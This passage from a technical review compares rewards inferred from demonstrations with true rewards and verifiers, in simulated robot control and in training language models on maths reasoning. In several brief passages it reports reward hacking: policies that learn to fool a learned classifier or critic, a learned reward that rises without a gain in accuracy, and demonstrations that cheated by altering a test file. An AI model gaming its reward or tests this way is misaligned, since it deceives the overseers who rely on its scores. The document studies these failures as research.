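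Neural networks complicate the argument because a reward model usually has the same architecture as the policy and could represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data. Using a policy's log-probabilities as the reward does not make learning easier. The result is closer to a value function, which has to account for everything that may follow each token, so it is as hard to learn as the policy.

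They tested the idea on summaries of forum posts, using language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The data were about 93,000 human preferences between summaries, with no perfect demonstrations. Both methods used DPO with the same settings. The one-stage method trained on the human preferences. The two-stage method drew 25 summaries per post from the language model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and trained on the best and worst summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

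Several simpler explanations did not account for the gap. Both methods took the same number of training steps, and nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice barely improved the result. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is easier than writing them.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the task so that checking a summary should be no easier than writing one. When summaries were limited to two words, the two-stage method gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. A checker for ROUGE-L needs the reference summary, and a model that has the reference can write it out.

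These results fit the hypothesis, but the altered tasks differ in other ways. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement, and the preferences for them came from GPT-4o instead of people. Under the hypothesis, the gap should also disappear with unlimited data, but it did not clearly narrow as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation needs far more data than they had. The evidence is indirect for perfect demonstrations, because each preference pair includes a rejected answer. Reward inference from demonstrations has to use the learner's own outputs as bad examples, and some of those may be as good as the expert's.

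### What practice costs

The learner has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, which can require a long search. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the worst case with a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step. The true reward is given only at the leftmost endpoint, and the expert always goes left. But a candidate reward can also reward some other endpoint, and the learner may have to search the whole tree to find which endpoints are rewarded. A tree with 20 steps has about a million endpoints, and one with 40 has about a trillion. An agent trained on the true reward also has to search, but its reward does not change from round to round.

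Demonstrations show where a good policy goes, so Swamy and colleagues (2023) have the learner start practicing from states the expert visited. One of their algorithms first learns a good policy for the last step of the episode, starting from the expert's states at that step. It then moves back one step at a time, keeping the later policies fixed. The number of interactions grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

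Always starting the learner in the expert's states weakens the guarantee. The learner gets little practice in the states its own mistakes would lead to, so the worst-case loss again grows like εH². FILTER, a combined algorithm, therefore mixes these restarts with ordinary starts.

Even with restarts, a learner that practises can find better actions than cloning would give it. Suppose an agent moves along three rows and earns a reward for staying in the top two, while the expert always stays in the middle. The learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down one time in ten, and its later policies go straight on. If the learner clones the expert's first step, it stays in the middle, so a tenth of the runs end up in the bottom row, losing about 10 points out of 100. With practice, it can do better by departing from the perfect demonstration and moving up first, so that the later mistake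 only brings it back to the middle. This works only if the candidate rewards already treat the top two rows alike, because the expert never enters the top row.

Restarts are easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real robot, which can't be placed in mid-air halfway through a backflip. Wu and colleagues instead make the learner pessimistic about actions missing from its data. In the tree, it assigns a low value to going right, which the expert never does, so it follows the expert without searching the other branches. The learner still runs its policy and adds the results to its data, so it can learn to recover from small mistakes.

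### Learners that cannot do what the expert does

Restarting in the expert's states assumes that the learner could reach them and continue from there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners for which this is false. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. A robot without a sense of touch may bring a peg to the edge of a hole and then fail to insert it.

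Practising from the expert's states can then waste effort. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never learn to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the learner benefits from also starting in states that its best available policy would visit. Nobody knows this policy in advance, but recordings of robots playing or performing the task imperfectly are likely to include some of the states it visits. In their control experiments, starting states from such data improved learning when they covered the best available policy's states better than the expert's states did. The learner may therefore gain more by practising from an imperfect run it can reproduce than from a perfect one it can't.

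They also give a bound for a learner that knows the dynamics but cannot match the expert:

loss ≤ 3/(1 − γ) · min_π ‖d^π − d^πE‖₁ + a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

Here d^π describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, and the minimum is over the policies available to the learner. The first term stays the same regardless of the number of demonstrations. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest possible mismatch of 0.1, it allows a loss of 30 points out of 100.

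When a learner can't match the expert's feature averages exactly, it has to choose which mismatch to accept, and the demonstrations may not show which one matters less. Suppose the expert is a slim robot that squeezes past the water bowl and docks in eight moves, while the learner is a wider robot that can either drive through the bowl in eight moves or go around it in ten. Driving through differs from the expert's averages by one visit to the bowl, and going around differs by two moves. A learner that compares these unscaled averages drives through the bowl and earns 2, while an agent trained on the true reward goes around and earns 10. Giving the bowl more weight in the comparison would correct the learner's choice, but the right weight depends on the true reward.

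## How do inferred rewards compare with the true reward in simulated control?

In simulated control, experimenters know the true reward because they used it to train the expert. They can hide it from a learner, let the learner infer a reward from the expert's demonstrations, and then score the resulting behaviour with the true reward. Learners trained on inferred rewards have often reached the expert's level in the environment where the expert acted. Results vary much more when the environment changes.

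### In the expert's own environment

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. They recorded datasets of different sizes from each expert, with about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration. The table gives the recovered share, calculated from the average returns, for the smallest and largest datasets in six of the tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and in the other five, a robot has to walk or run.

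| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | 101% / 108% | −4% / 84% |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 101% / 100% | 1% / 95% |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 73% / 102% | 0% / 24% |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 76% / 98% | 39% / 77% |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 107% / 108% | 13% / 59% |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | −61% / 89% | 82% / 98% |

GAIL needed four demonstrations, or about 200 recorded steps, to match the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It needed 11 on Walker and came close with 25 on Ant. On Reacher, behavioral cloning did better than GAIL, which did worse than random actions when given four demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, GAIL clearly outscored its expert, so that expert was good but not perfect.

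The averages for the five walking and running tasks cover 50 test runs but not repeated training, so chance may have affected the results. For example, the recovered share for cloning on Walker fell from 89% with 11 demonstrations to 19% with 18.

Ho and Ermon also ran two older methods that match average features, with the same demonstrations and amount of practice as GAIL. On Ant, both did far worse than random behaviour, while GAIL recovered at least 72% with every dataset. Because GAIL succeeded with the same demonstrations, the older methods' failure cannot be due to information missing from them. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to a set of allowed rewards too narrow to explain the expert.

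GAIL used 25 million practice steps on most of the walking tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) later cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average by reusing old practice runs.

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks to learn which design choices matter in adversarial imitation. They drew dozens of settings at random, dropped the clearly bad options and repeated the search. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. On the easier tasks, agents could get excellent results without special measures to stop the classifier from overfitting. A classifier that received only states did almost as well as one that also received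 actions. Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because the untrained classifier's rewards quickly made it worse.

Their scores average performance over all of training, so a score below the expert's does not mean that the final policy performed worse than the expert. They also used the true reward to choose the best settings, which an engineer without that reward could not do.

A single demonstration can be enough for some tasks. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) infers a reward that depends only on the state. Its algorithm trains an agent on the current reward and estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the agent. It then raises the reward along runs that contain many of the states the agent visits too rarely. With one demonstration, one version of f-IRL earned 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 90% on Walker2d, 94% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant.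 Sixteen demonstrations raised the Ant figure only to 84%, so the number of demonstrations probably did not limit performance on that task.

The same study found that AIRL earned almost nothing on three of these tasks and 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, even after extensive tuning. But AIRL did much better on the same four tasks in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022), which used eight demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The version whose reward depends on both state and action came within 3% of the expert or beat it on all four tasks, and so did GAIL. The state-only version, which is closer to the one Ni and colleagues ran, earned 66% of the expert's return on Walker2d and at least 92% on the other three tasks. The two studies trained the learner with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Orsini and colleagues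 found that the term in AIRL's classifier containing the learner's own policy significantly hurts performance. A low score for an inferred reward may therefore reflect how the researchers built the method.

### Can a new agent learn from the finished reward?

In adversarial imitation, the reward changes as the learner does, so at each stage it only has to score the learner's current behaviour correctly. A harder test is to freeze the final reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. Ni and colleagues did this with rewards inferred from one demonstration. The new agents reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant, about the same as the original learners.

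GAIL's final reward fails this test. In theory its classifier ends up giving every state-action pair the same reward, but Luo and colleagues found that the actual result can be worse. They saved the classifier at regular intervals during a GAIL run on HalfCheetah, then used each saved version to score the behaviour of a second agent as it improved from very bad to good by learning from the true reward. The early classifiers distinguished bad behaviour from the expert's. The late ones no longer did, and gave bad behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour. By then GAIL's own agent had long stopped behaving badly, so the classifier was no longer being trained on examples of bad behaviour.

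### What the end of an episode gives away

Some of the success in these tests may come from the rule for ending an episode rather than from the demonstrations. Many benchmarks end an episode as soon as the robot falls over, which gives the learner information about the task.

Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and gives every state-action pair a probability p = 1/2 of coming from the expert. Three common formulas turn this probability into a reward. The table shows the total reward under each formula for a robot that falls after 100 steps and for one that stays upright for 1,000.

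| Reward per step | Value at p = 1/2 | Falls after 100 steps | Upright for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p) | 0.69 | 69 | 693 |
| log p | −0.69 | −69 | −693 |
| log p − log(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first formula, which GAIL uses, the robot learns to stay upright even though the classifier has no information about the expert. With the second, it learns to fall over as quickly as possible. The third can be positive or negative, so it has no fixed bias toward long or short episodes.

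In Hopper, a reward that is always positive helps because staying upright is a large part of the task. In the vacuum-cleaner example, where the episode ends when the robot reaches its dock, a positive reward for every step would encourage the robot to keep driving around. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that such built-in biases suit some environments and lead to poor behaviour in others. To fix this, they added an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends. The classifier learns a reward for this state too, so the formula's sign no longer determines whether ending the episode is good or bad.

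Orsini and colleagues measured how much the bias matters. In five of their ten tasks, episodes ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, and longer episodes went with better behaviour. Without the artificial state, the always-positive reward did much better than the other formulas on these tasks, but adding the state removed this advantage. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitating the expert.

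HalfCheetah is a useful check because its episodes have a fixed length, so a method can't learn from early endings. With four demonstrations, GAIL still recovered all of the available improvement there, and f-IRL earned 94% of the expert's return with one. Information from early endings therefore can't explain all of the success. But high scores on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid are weaker evidence about the inferred reward unless the experimenters have removed the bias that early endings introduce.

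### The Ant with two disabled legs

Even a reusable reward may work only under the dynamics in which it was inferred, because an algorithm that observes behaviour in one environment cannot separate the true reward from a shaped version of it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this first in small random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. When AIRL inferred a reward from the state alone, it recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on that reward was still optimal under new dynamics. A reward that could also depend on the action explained the expert's behaviour equally well, but under new dynamics it led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

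The paper's best-known test uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The expert makes a healthy Ant run forwards. The experimenters then shrink and disable two front legs and train a new agent on the inferred reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeated the test, explains that the disabled robot can't move sideways, so it has to change its gait. With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn its body to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. Ni and colleagues later added two more methods, and the table combines the results of both papers.

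| What the agent received | Return on the disabled Ant | Percentage of the true-reward result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 | below 0% |
| Reward inferred by AIRL | 130.3 | 41% |
| Reward inferred by f-IRL | 141.1 | 45% |
| Reward inferred by a maximum-entropy method | 145.5 | 46% |
| Reward inferred by f-IRL, best run | 232.5 | 74% |
| True reward | 315.5 | 100% |

The *f-IRL* paper lists the copied policy's score on the disabled Ant as −29.9, which seems to be a transcription error. In the original AIRL results, the copied policy scores −29.9 in a maze and −58.8 on the disabled Ant. The percentages are simple ratios of scores, not shares of the improvement over an untrained agent, because the tables do not include an untrained agent.

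Inferring a reward clearly works better than copying here, since the copied policy does not move forwards at all. The gap to the true reward is harder to interpret, because Ni and colleagues trained their agents with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm but took the figures for AIRL and for the true reward from the earlier paper. They could not reproduce AIRL's score. A fair comparison would require training on the true reward with the newer algorithm as well, and the resulting gap could be larger or smaller.

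The 232.5 comes from an appendix, where Ni and colleagues report the best run with up to 50 demonstrations. They updated only their own method's score, so it should not be compared with the others as if it were an average. It does show that the gap can shrink, since more demonstrations and a good run together closed just over half of the distance between 141.1 and 315.5. The extra demonstrations may have helped, training may have gone better, or the best run may have happened to find a better reward among those that explain the expert's behaviour.

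Results also depend on how the body changes. *oIRL* (2020) reports that AIRL scored 134.3 on an Ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an Ant with all its legs doubled in length.

### When the inferred reward kept up with the true one

Luo and colleagues got a much better result under changed dynamics. They inferred rewards from eight demonstrations at normal gravity on each of four tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), then trained new agents in versions of the tasks where gravity ranged from about half to nearly twice normal. Agents trained on the inferred rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and learned faster.

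The DARL method changes GAIL by saving the classifier every five rounds and using the average reward from all the saved versions, about 100 in total. The early classifiers can still detect bad behaviour, so a new agent gets useful rewards from the start.

DARL also hides the dynamics from the classifier. Two networks compress the state and the action separately before the classifier receives them, and training penalises the compressed versions for containing information about the next state. If the classifier cannot predict the next state, it cannot easily build a shaping bonus into the reward.

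Luo and colleagues tested the inferred rewards directly by counting how often they agreed with the true reward on whether an update had improved the agent. DARL's reward agreed on 91% to 94% of updates, AIRL's state-only reward on 29% to 61%, and GAIL's final reward on 26% to 70%. Two unrelated rewards would agree about half the time.

Several differences could explain why DARL nearly closed a gap that remained on the disabled Ant. Changing gravity is a milder test than disabling legs, because the old gait still works to some extent. Luo and colleagues also used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both rewards, which makes the comparison fairer. The method also contributed. On HalfCheetah, the averaged reward without the penalty could train an agent at normal gravity, but under changed gravity the agent learned nothing.

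The result has limits. When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity, agents trained on DARL's reward for Ant did far worse than the policy copied directly from GAIL. They suggest that Ant has too many state and action variables for the networks to filter out all the information about the dynamics. The strength of the penalty also has to suit the task. They used a value more than 3,000 times larger for Ant than for Hopper, and the right value would be hard to choose without the true reward. DARL's reward is also always positive, so on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant it may have benefited from information leaked through episode endings. However, DARL also kept up with the true reward on HalfCheetah, which does not have this problem.

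### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

DARL tries to remove the influence of the dynamics from demonstrations in one environment, whereas Villin and colleagues observed the expert in several. They used small environments where they could calculate the best policy for any reward exactly. An agent with the true reward would therefore lose nothing, and any loss from an inferred reward must come from errors in that reward. Their results thus measure missing information more cleanly than the Ant scores do, although on much simpler problems. Their expert maximises a bonus for varied behaviour as well as the reward, so it reveals more about the reward than a strictly optimal expert would.

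They built four kinds of training sets, each with ten versions of the dynamics for an environment with 20 states and five actions:

- *Equivalent* dynamics all reveal the same information about the reward.
- *Similar* dynamics allow a reward inferred in one to work well in the others.
- *Uniformly diverse* dynamics allow only weak transfer between any two.
- *Arbitrarily diverse* dynamics allow good transfer between some pairs and poor transfer between others.

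When the environments had equivalent dynamics, the choice of method and where the expert acted made little difference, and cloning was competitive with reward inference. As the sets of environments became more diverse, methods that used demonstrations from only one environment increasingly stopped improving, however many they received.

After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 versions of the dynamics it had not seen. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

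| Method | Where the expert acted | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | The most informative dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Taking turns | All ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward did slightly worse than cloning. Reward inference did better when the expert acted in several environments. In the uniformly diverse set, taking turns among the environments was almost as good as choosing them, because every version of the dynamics provided new information. In the arbitrarily diverse set, some versions were largely redundant, and choosing reduced the worst loss by about a third compared with taking turns.

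Some loss can remain in unseen dynamics even with unlimited demonstrations. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Villin and colleagues prove a bound of the form

loss ≤ C/N + g · B²,

where N is the number of demonstrations and C depends on the problem. B limits the size of the reward's weights, and g measures how much the best behaviour in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the training dynamics reveal. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the second does not. Only a different set of training environments can reduce it. If the training set reveals everything that matters in the new environment, g is zero and the remaining loss disappears.

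The largest saving in demonstrations came from a set of 100 random mazes, in which the expert earned rewards for reaching and waiting at one of three goals. The version of active selection that chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The version that first cycled through the mazes, as the proof requires, caught up after about 60.

The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert moved at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. An expert without the bonus for variety could act optimally there by standing still, so its perfect demonstrations would reveal less about the reward.

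## How do inferred rewards compare with verifiers in training language models?

An inferred reward has to produce a language model that can answer new questions, but it doesn't have to keep working after a change of body or gravity, because a language model's dynamics never change. Two methods can be compared directly with a verifier. RARO infers a reward from experts' answers, and R-AIRL infers one from experts' full reasoning.

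### A critic that compares two answers

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method from Cai and colleagues, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model receives a question, reasons in writing and gives an answer. As the critic, it receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer unlabeled, reasons about them, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

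The critic and the policy both learn by reinforcement. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer instead of the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. If both answers are correct and their style doesn't reveal which is the expert's, guessing would give the critic 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie, and the policy receives 0.6. If the policy's answer is wrong and the critic notices, the policy receives 0. A critic that checks answers well therefore rewards the policy as a verifier would, but on a different scale.

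Ties also help to avoid a problem with GAIL's classifier, which becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert. A critic that judged one answer at a time would likewise have to guess more often as the policy improved. Cai and colleagues found that this guessing made the policy's reward very noisy.

The method starts from the likelihood of the expert's answers. If r is the reward and β the weight of a penalty for departing from the starting model π₀, the best policy is

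π(a | q) ∝ π₀(a | q) exp(r(a, q) / β).

To make the expert's answers more likely, the reward's parameters should move in the direction

(1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on policy answers).

Maximum-entropy methods use this comparison. It needs only samples of the policy's answers, whereas direct copying is impractical because it requires summing over every possible line of reasoning. The paired critic with ties is a practical change that the derivation does not cover.

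### Results on Countdown and DeepMath

Cai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. Each model could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The recovered shares are calculated from these scores.

| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | RLVR | Share, SFT | Share, RARO |
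|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 69% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 29% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 | −2% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | −9% | 60% |

The choice of test questions gives each DeepMath score a standard deviation of about 2 points, which makes the recovered shares uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points. The shares for the three model sizes are therefore indistinguishable, but the share on Countdown is clearly higher. These error estimates do not include variation between training runs.

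On Countdown, the difference between SFT and RARO seems to come largely from search. It cannot come from the demonstrations, because both learned from the same expert answers. The SFT model solved 40.7% of the puzzles whatever its token limit, while the RARO model solved 33.1% with 256 tokens, 54.4% with 2,048 and 61.3% with 4,096. In one example, the RARO model had to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. It tried 19 expressions, noting whether each was too high or too low, before it found 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)). The demonstrations contained only finished solutions, so the model must have developed this search through practice.

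RARO took more training steps than RLVR to reach a similar score on Countdown, because the critic has to learn to evaluate answers before its feedback can improve the model. Each step also took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO still used a verifier in part, because for every method Cai and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on a set of validation problems, and on these two tasks that score came from the verifier.

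They also removed one part of RARO at a time, using the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | 55% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | 46% |
| No ties | 38.6 | 42% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 | 34% |
| Critic does not reason before judging | 35.9 | 30% |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4 | 27% |

Without written reasoning, the critic always declared a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without a store of earlier answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic defaulted to ties as well. Every version had the same demonstrations, yet the weakest recovered only half as much as the full method, so the training procedure could also explain some of the remaining gap to RLVR.

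### Inferring a reward from reasoning traces

R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), the method of Fanconi and colleagues, trains a classifier on whole reasoning traces. If every expert trace were labelled good and every model trace bad, the classifier could succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label a model's trace good if its final answer matches the expert's, and bad otherwise. They also add expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a flipped plus sign or a changed number, and label these bad.

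The classifier estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good trace, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). In the sparse version, the classifier scores only the last token, with the whole trace as input, and all earlier tokens receive the same score. The interval version scores every 15 tokens, and the dense version scores every token.

The table compares the sparse version, usually the best of the three, with SFT on the same traces and with training on a verifier that checks final answers. Scores are the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

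| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
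| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Training with the verifier gave higher scores than R-AIRL in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be chance. The comparison does not include the untrained models, so it does not give the share of the verifier's total gain that R-AIRL recovered. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, R-AIRL improved on SFT by 15.7 points, compared with 18.9 for the verifier. On MMLU-Pro with Llama3.1-8B, the verifier improved on SFT by only 1.2 points, and R-AIRL scored 3.9 points below SFT.

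### When the learned reward rises and accuracy does not

Fanconi and colleagues found that while training Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. This was more common with denser rewards. The model trained with dense rewards finished at 43.8%, below the 48.1% reached with SFT. The worst result was on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with sparse rewards and only 38.4% with dense ones.

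They blame the classifier's mistakes. A dense reward uses hundreds of the classifier's judgements per trace, many of them about tokens whose merit is hard to assess, and the policy can raise its reward by writing whatever the classifier wrongly approves of. If a verifier makes no mistakes, its average verdict is the model's accuracy on the training questions, so the model can raise its reward only by answering more of them correctly.

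The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the policy reasons well either. If it falls to 50%, the classifier can no longer tell good traces from bad ones, which may be because the policy now reasons well or only because it has learned to fool the classifier. The experimenters could find out which by checking answers on held-out questions, but that requires the true reward. Fanconi and colleagues used this kind of check to choose models, keeping the version with the best validation accuracy from each run.

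### When the expert's answer already contains the verifier

It is unclear how much R-AIRL infers about the reward, because it sorts traces by their final answers. A verifier for these datasets compares the model's final answer with the correct one. R-AIRL compares it with the expert's answer, which gives the same result when the expert is right. On MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice, both methods check whether the model picked the right option. R-AIRL therefore starts with the labels a verifier would give on the training questions and trains a classifier to predict them. It probably performs worse than the verifier more because of the classifier's errors and unstable training than because it lacks information about the reward.

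An ablation shows how much the method depends on these verdicts. With interval rewards, Qwen2.5-3B reached 56% on GSM8K when the labels used agreement with the expert's answer and 31% without it. Without the agreement labels, the classifier scored a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen wrong one 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The agreement labels raised this to 77%. Adding damaged expert traces raised it further, to 85%, but barely changed the accuracy of the trained policy, which stayed between 56% and 58%.

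For a question with a single right answer, a perfect demonstration supplies nearly the whole reward. If a* is the expert's answer to question q, then

r(q, a) = 1 if a is equivalent to a*, and 0 otherwise.

Only the rule for which answers are equivalent is missing, for example that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. On the lava map, an optimal route barely constrained the penalty for lava. Here an optimal answer determines the reward of every other answer, because the person who sets up the training knows from the type of question, not from the demonstration, that all other answers are wrong and equally bad.

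Unlike the expert's answers, a learned reward can score responses to questions outside the dataset. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces for each test question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of 27 settings. Classifiers also helped to choose between traces on datasets they weren't trained on, so they must have learned something about reasoning beyond a list of correct answers. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen2.5-7B model that dense rewards had made worse, but that model still scored well below SFT.

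They also tested whether the learned reward could locate a mistake, by planting one error in a correct GSM8K trace and looking for the sharpest fall in reward. With the best classifier, the fall came within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, about 30 percentage points better than chance. The test favoured the method because the planted errors were changed operators and numbers, and the classifier had trained on the same kinds of errors.

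### Why checking is easier in Countdown than in DeepMath

A Countdown puzzle can have many right answers. If the expert solves a puzzle with (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) is also correct, and some sets of numbers allow completely different solutions. A program that accepted only the expert's expression would reject the others. The real verifier doesn't need the expert's expression, because it can evaluate any proposal and check that it uses the given numbers.

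RARO's critic can do the same in a few lines of writing. In one example from Cai and colleagues, it calculated that one answer came to 24 and the other to 87, and chose the first. Much of the definition of success was already in the prompt, which included the puzzle's rules and an instruction to work out which answer is correct, so the critic didn't have to infer this test from the demonstrations. The 94% recovered share on Countdown is therefore weaker evidence about what experts' behaviour reveals than it first appears.

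In DeepMath, the expert's answer would be enough to check the policy's answer, but RARO doesn't tell the critic which of the two is the expert's. Without that label, the critic often has to solve the problem itself. Given two answers to a double integral, it worked out the integral, got π, and chose the answer that matched. A critic that can't solve a problem will struggle to judge answers to it, so its judgments are least reliable on the problems where the policy most needs help. In an ablation study, Cai and colleagues report that the critic settled into calling ties about 70% of the time. If those comparisons came from DeepMath, where the finished 1.5B model solved only 41.3% of the test problems, many of the ties probably rewarded wrong answers.

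The demonstrations therefore contain the information needed for the roughly 40% of the improvement that RARO failed to recover with the 7B model. If the critic knew which answer was the expert's, it could check the policy's answer against that one, as a verifier does. RARO hides which answer is the expert's because Cai and colleagues designed it for tasks such as writing poetry, where an answer can differ from the expert's and still be good. The contrast between the two tasks fits the theory that rewards are easiest to learn when checking is simpler than solving, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

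An easy check helps only if the critic can carry it out. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a language model with an added classification layer as the critic, so it scored answers without writing out any reasoning. They gave it 22,000 examples of people fixing bugs in short programs. A 7B policy trained only on the critic's score learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. They attribute this to the size of an edit being visible in the demonstrations, while its correctness is only implicit.

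Likewise, in a programming version of Countdown, a policy trained on the classifier's score alone barely improved at the puzzles, although RARO had come close to the verifier on ordinary Countdown. The comparison is imperfect because one in ten of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations for this task cheated by altering the test file. But their result agrees with RARO's ablation, in which a critic that could not reason was nearly useless.

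A fixed reward can also do fairly well. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5B model for how closely its answer resembled the expert's text. With a standard training algorithm, this reward brought accuracy to 45.1% on Countdown and 38.5% on DeepMath, which correspond to recovered shares of about 77% and 41%. RARO's shares were 94% and 55%, so on these tasks the learned critic added only 14 to 17 percentage points to the share recovered by text matching. The comparison is approximate, because Hernandez and colleagues list the same scores for RARO and the verifier as Cai and colleagues, and the training settings may have differed.

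### Rewarding the likelihood of the expert's answer

Between text matching and a learned critic lies a reward that uses the model's own probabilities. The model writes its reasoning z for a question q, and the training program then calculates how probable the expert's answer a* would be as the next piece of text. The reward is either this probability or its logarithm:

r = π(a* | q, z) or r = log π(a* | q, z).

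The probability reward has the same average as an exact-match verifier, but it is less noisy. If the model would write the expert's answer 30% of the time after some reasoning, a verifier that accepts only that answer gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while the probability reward gives 0.3 every time. Taking the logarithm gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. When the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the probability reward increases by only 0.01, but its logarithm increases by 0.69.

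Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared both versions with an exact-match verifier. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on MATH and DeepScaleR, two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over two training runs, when the model always picks the most probable next token.

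| Model and dataset | Untrained | Exact match | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 |

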